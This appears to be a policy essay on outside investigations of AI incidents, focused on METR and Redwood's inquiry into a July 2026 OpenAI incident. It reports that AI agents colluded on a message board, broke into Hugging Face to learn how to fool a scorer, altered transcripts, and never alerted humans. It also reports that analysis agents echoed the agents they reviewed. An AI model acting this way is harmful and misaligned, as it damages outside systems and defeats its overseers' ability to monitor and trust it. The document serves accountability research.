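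Before any material leaves the secure environment, a reviewer employed by the authority checks it for model weights, live passwords, working attacks and personal data. The company lists its secrets in advance, and the reviewer consults it only about doubtful items. An export limit of 100 megabytes a day would give investigators ample room for their notes, while smuggling out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than 27 years. The limit wouldn't protect a training method that fits on one page, so a person still has to read the exports.

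The law names a technical adjudicator, perhaps a retired engineer with a small staff, before any incident to settle disputes over access. The company can object on the two grounds in Article 40 and must propose an alternative that would answer the same question. The adjudicator decides within two working days. Either side can appeal to a judge, but investigators keep whatever access is not in dispute. If the company objects to an examination of the model's internals, for example, investigators can continue their reruns.

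To check compliance, investigators compare the model's hash with the one the company committed to, and draw random samples from the logs the company classified as irrelevant. They also check the company's records against evidence it doesn't control. If the hospital's servers recorded 400 connections from the agent and the transcripts account for only 310, the company has to explain the other 90. A named executive signs a statement that the evidence is complete, and faces penalties if they knew it was false. The authority publishes the number of requests the company refused or answered late.

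Legal agreements and code review took much of the effort in Google's pilot, which had willing participants and no deadline. Developers and the authority should therefore sign the agreements in advance and rehearse the procedure once a year, using an old model and an invented incident.

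## How the July 2026 OpenAI incident was investigated

METR and Redwood Research had no ready-made protocol when they investigated OpenAI's July break-in. They agreed terms with the company on July 29, 2026, eight days after it disclosed the incident, and started work at its offices that evening. Their inquiry is probably the most detailed public example of outsiders examining an AI company's records after a serious incident, and it depended entirely on OpenAI's consent.

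### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days on site in total. METR charged no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. It values that use at about $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13. It told METR that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates as July 7 to 13, the period that almost all the transcripts cover. Either way, METR could not investigate the message boards that agents had been using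 in training since May, or the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

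OpenAI requested the question about the test. The others closely resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. The question about the test was worth asking, even though a company might welcome an answer that puts some of the blame on a flawed test. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted method, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

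The agreement excluded three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The inquiry was therefore almost entirely about the agents rather than the company, which is a serious limitation because some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

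METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and METR could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. Outside readers cannot compare these paraphrases with the original reasoning, which matters because METR was sometimes unsure what that reasoning meant.

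### What the investigators saw

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. These made up more than 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked down the model's weights by July 23 and stopped all use of the model on July 25, four days before the investigators arrived. It also told METR that its own researchers could not use the model. The investigators could read what the agents had written about their motives, but could not test those explanations by rerunning the model.

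### How the picture changed

The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which transcripts OpenAI had given them.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study the board | Main types of message identified; still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
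| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had | Most messages matched to their authors; joint projects traced from start to finish |

OpenAI had assembled the original 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method was more likely to find agents that took part in the attack than those whose earlier work had led to it. The broader search looked for any agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the main message board during the week of the attack.

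With this larger set, the investigators could see which agents had written and read each message. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a name, usually that of an agent that handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of what had happened, and of the agents' goals, "shifted greatly" during the last visit.

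The final report also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. According to earlier accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained by the wrong method, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

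This explanation is plausible but not certain. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed to be looking mainly for information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly for solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two goals were often hard to tell apart.

Other findings are easier to verify. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, often after writing that it was outside their task. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

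On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for more complete data. OpenAI initially chose to continue with the data it had already provided, because reconstructing the rest would take substantial extra time. METR accepted this as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI agreed to the broader search after its own analysis confirmed how much was missing. Without that search, the public would have received a report based on roughly 30% of the activity in the attack.

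### Testing whether the records were complete

METR discovered the gap in the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they had been complete, METR would have found every agent there.

On the second visit, METR could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample. After the third visit's transcripts arrived, METR ran the test again on 100 new messages about any subject.

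| Test | Messages | Authors found | Range compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, about 285 transcripts | 15 | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI, same transcripts | About 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| METR, about 1,300 transcripts | 100 | 99 (99%) | 95% to almost 100% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals. METR's original 15 messages were enough to show that something was badly wrong, but too few to show how much was missing. OpenAI's larger sample gave a more precise estimate, and the company put the true figure at roughly 30% because its search had probably missed some matches.

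In the final test, METR traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them. It matched six more to a likely author without finding the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but captured only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

A sample of 100 is likely to reveal large gaps but can miss small, important ones. If 1% of the messages came from agents doing something much worse than the rest, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time. The test also doesn't cover agents that read the board without posting. Some agents exchanged files through other services, although METR's scans suggest this was a small share of their communication.

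Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so comparing them with the about 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded on its own servers would have been a more independent test. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts. METR found only small changes but could not rule out larger ones.

### Who read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if the average was only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300. Three people reading 12 hours a day for six days could have finished about two transcripts between them.

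The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model used by the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute on the last visit, ten times the original limit. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators spot-checked what they could. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

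Some of the mistakes were serious. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it hasn't caught.

Bias in the analysis agents is a harder problem than carelessness. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. An analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

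METR noticed no case in which Sol lied to the investigators, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans deserves particular caution, because Sol did the search and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Counts that a simple text search can reproduce, such as how many agents used the board, are more reliable.

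Without AI, the investigators could not have covered this much evidence in six days. They could have reduced the conflict of interest by having another developer's model repeat the most important searches. OpenAI might have objected to a competitor's model reading its agents' raw reasoning, but running a model with public weights on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

### The dispute over independence

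Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers. They object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and that it will decide what to do about the findings. They accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the limits, but think it should not have been the one to set them. Cotra publicly agreed that nobody should have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in investigators or share data.

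METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let the investigators in during its own inquiry, shared unredacted transcripts, made staff available during a busy period, and supplied more data when the investigators showed that they needed it. The final visit counts strongly in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have published an incomplete account in early August that few outsiders could have challenged.

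METR also admits it knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive claims.

Readers cannot tell which passages those judgement calls changed. The report includes plenty that must have been uncomfortable for OpenAI, so METR did not suppress everything awkward. But it revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, and a wish to be invited back would most easily affect those. By refusing a fee, METR avoided a more obvious conflict of interest, but it still depended on OpenAI for access.

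In September, lawmakers made separate demands for further information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Toh argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. That examination would include much of what METR's terms left out.

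METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident and about patterns across the industry at a Senate hearing on September 30 (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators could therefore question Painter, whose inquiry had excluded OpenAI's conduct, but not Altman, who was responsible for that conduct.

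### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day METR published its report. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and used them in its analysis, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI's report covers a much longer period. It traces the agents' use of the software repository back to April 20 and describes the break-in to the company's own systems on July 19. It also describes an important missed warning on June 27, when a security alert led staff to the same cyber test. They found that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. This happened within the period METR examined, but METR's questions did not cover OpenAI's response.

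The report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It does not explain why the staff on call thought the test could continue, a question an accident investigator would ask them directly. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI examined one of the training runs that had contributed to the internal model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This is useful evidence about where the behaviour came from, but METR's terms excluded that question, so nobody independent has confirmed the finding. Nor has anyone independent confirmed OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

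The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for material that would help them solve their tasks, while METR puts more weight on their efforts to fool the scorer. The difference matters because removing the impossible tasks might fix the problem if agents cheat only when they are stuck, but not if they have learned to work together against whatever is grading them.

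Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents, any code snippets, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. METR quotes many messages but describes the instructions only in general terms. OpenAI retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers and had it validate OpenAI's key findings. Companies sometimes use this kind of arrangement to argue that an expert's work is privileged, so investigators may find CrowdStrike's work harder to obtain than the logs.

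### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR has better terms than it had with OpenAI for its next inquiry, which will cover the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's terms largely prevented.

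The core evidence is also far smaller, with seven runs across the four incidents, each involving a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. People could read those transcripts closely and use AI analysis only for the wider search. Anthropic has published the transcript of the most worrying run, so outsiders can check at least part of whatever METR concludes.

Assembling transcripts for METR had already led Anthropic to the fourth incident, which suggests that preparing evidence for an outsider can make a company search more carefully. METR appears not to have published any findings by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the extra time and access produced a better investigation.

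Control over publication could still be a problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto an October review of part of its risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and they expected different terms in future. METR had much deeper access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. If the incident inquiry follows the later review's terms, Anthropic will have about as much control over the published report as OpenAI had, but less control over the evidence.

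### A checklist for judging an investigation

The following questions can be applied to any outside investigation of an AI incident. The ratings are for METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI.

| Question | July 2026 inquiry | Would a legal duty have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | Poor: OpenAI | Yes |
| Who set the scope? | Partial: OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | Yes |
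| Could the investigators search the records themselves? | Poor: they had to request each dataset | Yes |
| Did they test whether the records were complete? | Good: they found a large gap and got it filled | Yes, by making such tests routine |
| Could they run the models involved? | Poor: not the main one | Yes, with a secure place to run it |
| Could they question staff? | Partial: nine researchers, all voluntarily | Yes, especially for staff who handled the alerts |
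| Could people check the analysis by hand? | Poor: a few excerpts | No; this takes time and staff |
| Did the analysis tools come from someone other than the company? | Poor: OpenAI's own model, which took part in the incident | Partly; somebody has to provide the alternative |
| Who controlled publication? | Partial: OpenAI could redact, but METR could flag important gaps | Yes |
| Could the investigators criticise the company without risking future access? | Poor: METR admits weighing this | Yes |
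| Did they disclose their limitations? | Good: in detail | Not needed here |

A legal disclosure duty would have helped most in investigating the company's conduct. An authority could have extended the period under review back to May, obtained the alerts of June 27 and July 5, and asked the people who handled them why testing continued. It could also have required OpenAI to keep the encrypted internal model available for supervised reruns.

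A legal right of access would also have dealt with METR's worry about future invitations, since an investigator would not need to be invited. A private contractor working for the authority might still hope for other work from the company, so the authority would have to restrict such work.

Legal powers alone can yield less information than cooperation. METR had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks of starting work. California, which had subpoena power, alleged in November that OpenAI had given it little beyond public information and redacted communications. To investigate effectively, an authority would have needed METR's technical skill, California's legal powers, and terms that OpenAI could not spend months negotiating.

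The transcripts would have taken just as long to read under any statute. Some activity was also missing because agents' working environments had reset, and only better logging before the incident could have saved it. To check the AI analysis against the original records that survived, an authority would need enough staff. At the 100 hours per transcript assumed earlier, ten people could read a random 5% of the 1,300 transcripts in about four months. That would be too slow for urgent repairs, but it would give a reliable estimate of how often the AI analysis was wrong, which METR had no time to produce.
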